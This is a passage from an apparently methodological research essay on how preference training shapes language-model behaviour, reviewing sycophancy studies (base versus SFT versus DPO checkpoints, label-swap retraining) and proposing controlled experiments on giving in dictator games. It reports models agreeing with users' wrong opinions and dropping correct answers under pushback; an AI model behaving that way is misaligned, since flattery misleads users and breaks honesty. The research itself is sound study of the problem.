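A study with a standard error of 3.6 points would detect a change of about 10 points most of the time, but it would usually miss a fall of 4 points, the average across the seven lineages in the long donation games. Detecting a fall that small would take about 50 lineages and 100 prompts under the same assumptions, and far fewer than 50 suitable lineages seem to be public. A small average effect across models may therefore be undetectable for now. A small effect in one lineage is much easier to detect because variation between lineages no longer matters. With 100 prompts and 50 answers to each, the standard error for that lineage would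 be about 1.5 points.

### What happened with sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when the users are wrong. Researchers often blame RLHF for it, and the history of that claim shows that generalising from one developer's models is risky.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that Anthropic's large base models already tended to agree with an opinion the user had stated. RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But when another researcher ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models, the base models agreed with the user only slightly more often than chance, if at all, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both agreed more than 90% of the time. Text-davinci-002 is a supervised model that many people mistook for an RLHF model, so the tendency seems to have appeared before RLHF in OpenAI's models too.

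Differences in method didn't explain the disagreement about base models. The researcher who ran the OpenAI test tried a prompt ending closer to Anthropic's, and also tried counting which answer was more likely instead of averaging probabilities, but neither changed the results much. The two companies' base models presumably differed, perhaps because of their training text. A researcher with access to only one company's models could have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about base models in general.

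Newer replications cover more developers. Yang and colleagues ran the questions from Perez and colleagues and two other tests on three open model lineages. In one of the other tests, a user disputes the model's correct answer with increasingly forceful arguments. The table shows the percentage of the time that models agreed with the user's opinion and the percentage of the time that they abandoned a correct answer.

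| Lineage | Opinions: base | SFT | After preference training | Disputed answers: base | SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| OLMo-3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Tülu-3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |

These base models agreed with users' opinions much more often than the 50% expected by chance, so OpenAI's result doesn't generalise either. The SFT models were more sycophantic than the base models in one test and less so in the other. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause. Their conclusion seems right for these lineages, but all three used DPO or a similar method, so the result is weak evidence about RLHF in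 the strict sense.

Yao and colleagues found that researchers had also disagreed because they were measuring two different behaviours. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, the claim already influenced all the base models in their five lineages, and it had more influence when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The second behaviour, abandoning an answer after a user objected, was largely absent from base models and appeared after post-training. SFT alone was enough to produce it. Studies of giving could disagree for the same reason, as Zephyr's opposite results in two games suggest.

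A single unusual model family can also reverse the conclusion. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave five base models and their assistant versions the same prompts, some of which contained a misleading hint. In four families, the base model switched to the hinted answer less than 4% as often as the assistant did. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the base model switched about one and a half times as often as the assistant, so someone who had tested only Qwen would have concluded that post-training makes models less suggestible. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because earlier assistants were used to prepare Qwen's pretraining data.

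### Retraining one model

A comparison of released checkpoints can't show which part of the preference stage changed a model, because the developer chose the prompts, answers, labels and length of training together. To separate their effects, researchers have to run the training themselves.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did this for sycophancy. They first measured how often OLMo-3 dropped a correct answer when challenged, averaging over 11 different challenges. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. (Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points between the same two stages, with different questions and challenges, so the choice of test matters even for one pair of checkpoints.)

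They then retrained the SFT checkpoint 15 times, each time with one model writing all the preferred answers and another writing all the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the retrained model became, which accounted for 76% of the variation. With the original pair of models, the retrained checkpoint dropped correct answers 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the labels must have caused the difference.

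An experiment on giving could follow the same plan. Every run in this table would start from the same SFT checkpoint.

| Preference training | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Original comparisons, with DPO | Whether this training changes giving |
| Original comparisons, with RLHF | Whether the method matters |
| Preferred and rejected labels swapped | Whether the change depends on what the raters preferred |
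| Labels assigned at random | Whether extra training changes giving by itself |
| All material on money and sharing removed | Whether the change requires such material |
| The same amount of other material removed | Whether a smaller dataset explains the difference |

Removing the material on money and sharing from the preference data may not remove the effect on giving. The preference data that Blank and colleagues studied contained no open examples of a model giving in to a user who was wrong. They tried to find the comparisons responsible for sycophancy and removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000, with little effect. If giving changed just as much after training without the material on money and sharing, the change would be a side effect of preferences about other things. If the change disappeared, the researcher could attribute it to that material only if the change remained after removing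 a random set of the same size instead.

The preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference data may also be too similar to change giving much. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on different SFT data, then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, and tracked the models' positions on contested topics such as immigration. SFT set most of these positions, and standard preference data changed them less, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. Bhatia and colleagues call the later changes minimal, which seems to understate them, since support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

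One set of comparisons was constructed so that the preferred answer supported a position and the rejected one opposed it. Training on these with DPO raised one Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, while PPO hardly changed it. A study of giving should therefore include both comparisons that always favour the more generous answer, to show what preference training can do, and ordinary comparisons, to show what it usually does. The difference between DPO and PPO is also a good reason not to treat a DPO result as evidence about RLHF.

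Each training recipe needs to be run several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. If giving varied across runs of each recipe with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure), the difference between two recipes run once each would have a standard error of 5.7 points, not counting uncertainty from prompts. With five runs of each recipe, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points.

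Researchers could also predict the direction of the change before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers, and reports that a measure of this predicts the direction in practice. The same reasoning applies to gifts. When the reward differences are small relative to β, the formula for the best new model implies:

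change in average gift ≈ covariance of gift and reward / β

The covariance is positive if the reward model tends to score larger gifts higher. A researcher could estimate it by sampling answers to the dictator game from the SFT model and scoring them with the reward model. In the earlier example, the SFT model gave 36.5 points on average, and the even split had an advantage of 1 after division by β. The approximation predicts that giving rises by 4.7 points in that case, and the exact rise is 5.1. If the covariance is close to zero but training still changes giving substantially, the change probably comes from training on other prompts.

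### What each kind of evidence supports

The conclusions below assume that the researcher has ruled out random answers and sampling noise. They run from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. One prompt on one pair of checkpoints supports a claim about that pair and that prompt, such as "this model gave 8 points less after RLHF when we asked it to divide $100 with a stranger". Another wording could reverse the result.

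2. Many prompts on one pair support a claim about how giving changed in that model across the whole population of prompts. They don't show that other models change in the same way, or which part of the training was responsible.

3. Many lineages, each tested with many prompts, support a claim about what usually happens to giving during preference training in models of that kind. If most of the lineages used DPO, the claim is about preference training in general, and a claim about RLHF needs several lineages that used RLHF.

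4. Only a controlled training run, repeated with different seeds, supports the claim that particular preferences caused the change. That claim covers the SFT checkpoint the researcher started from, so to say that preference training changes giving in language models generally, researchers would have to repeat the experiment from several unrelated checkpoints.
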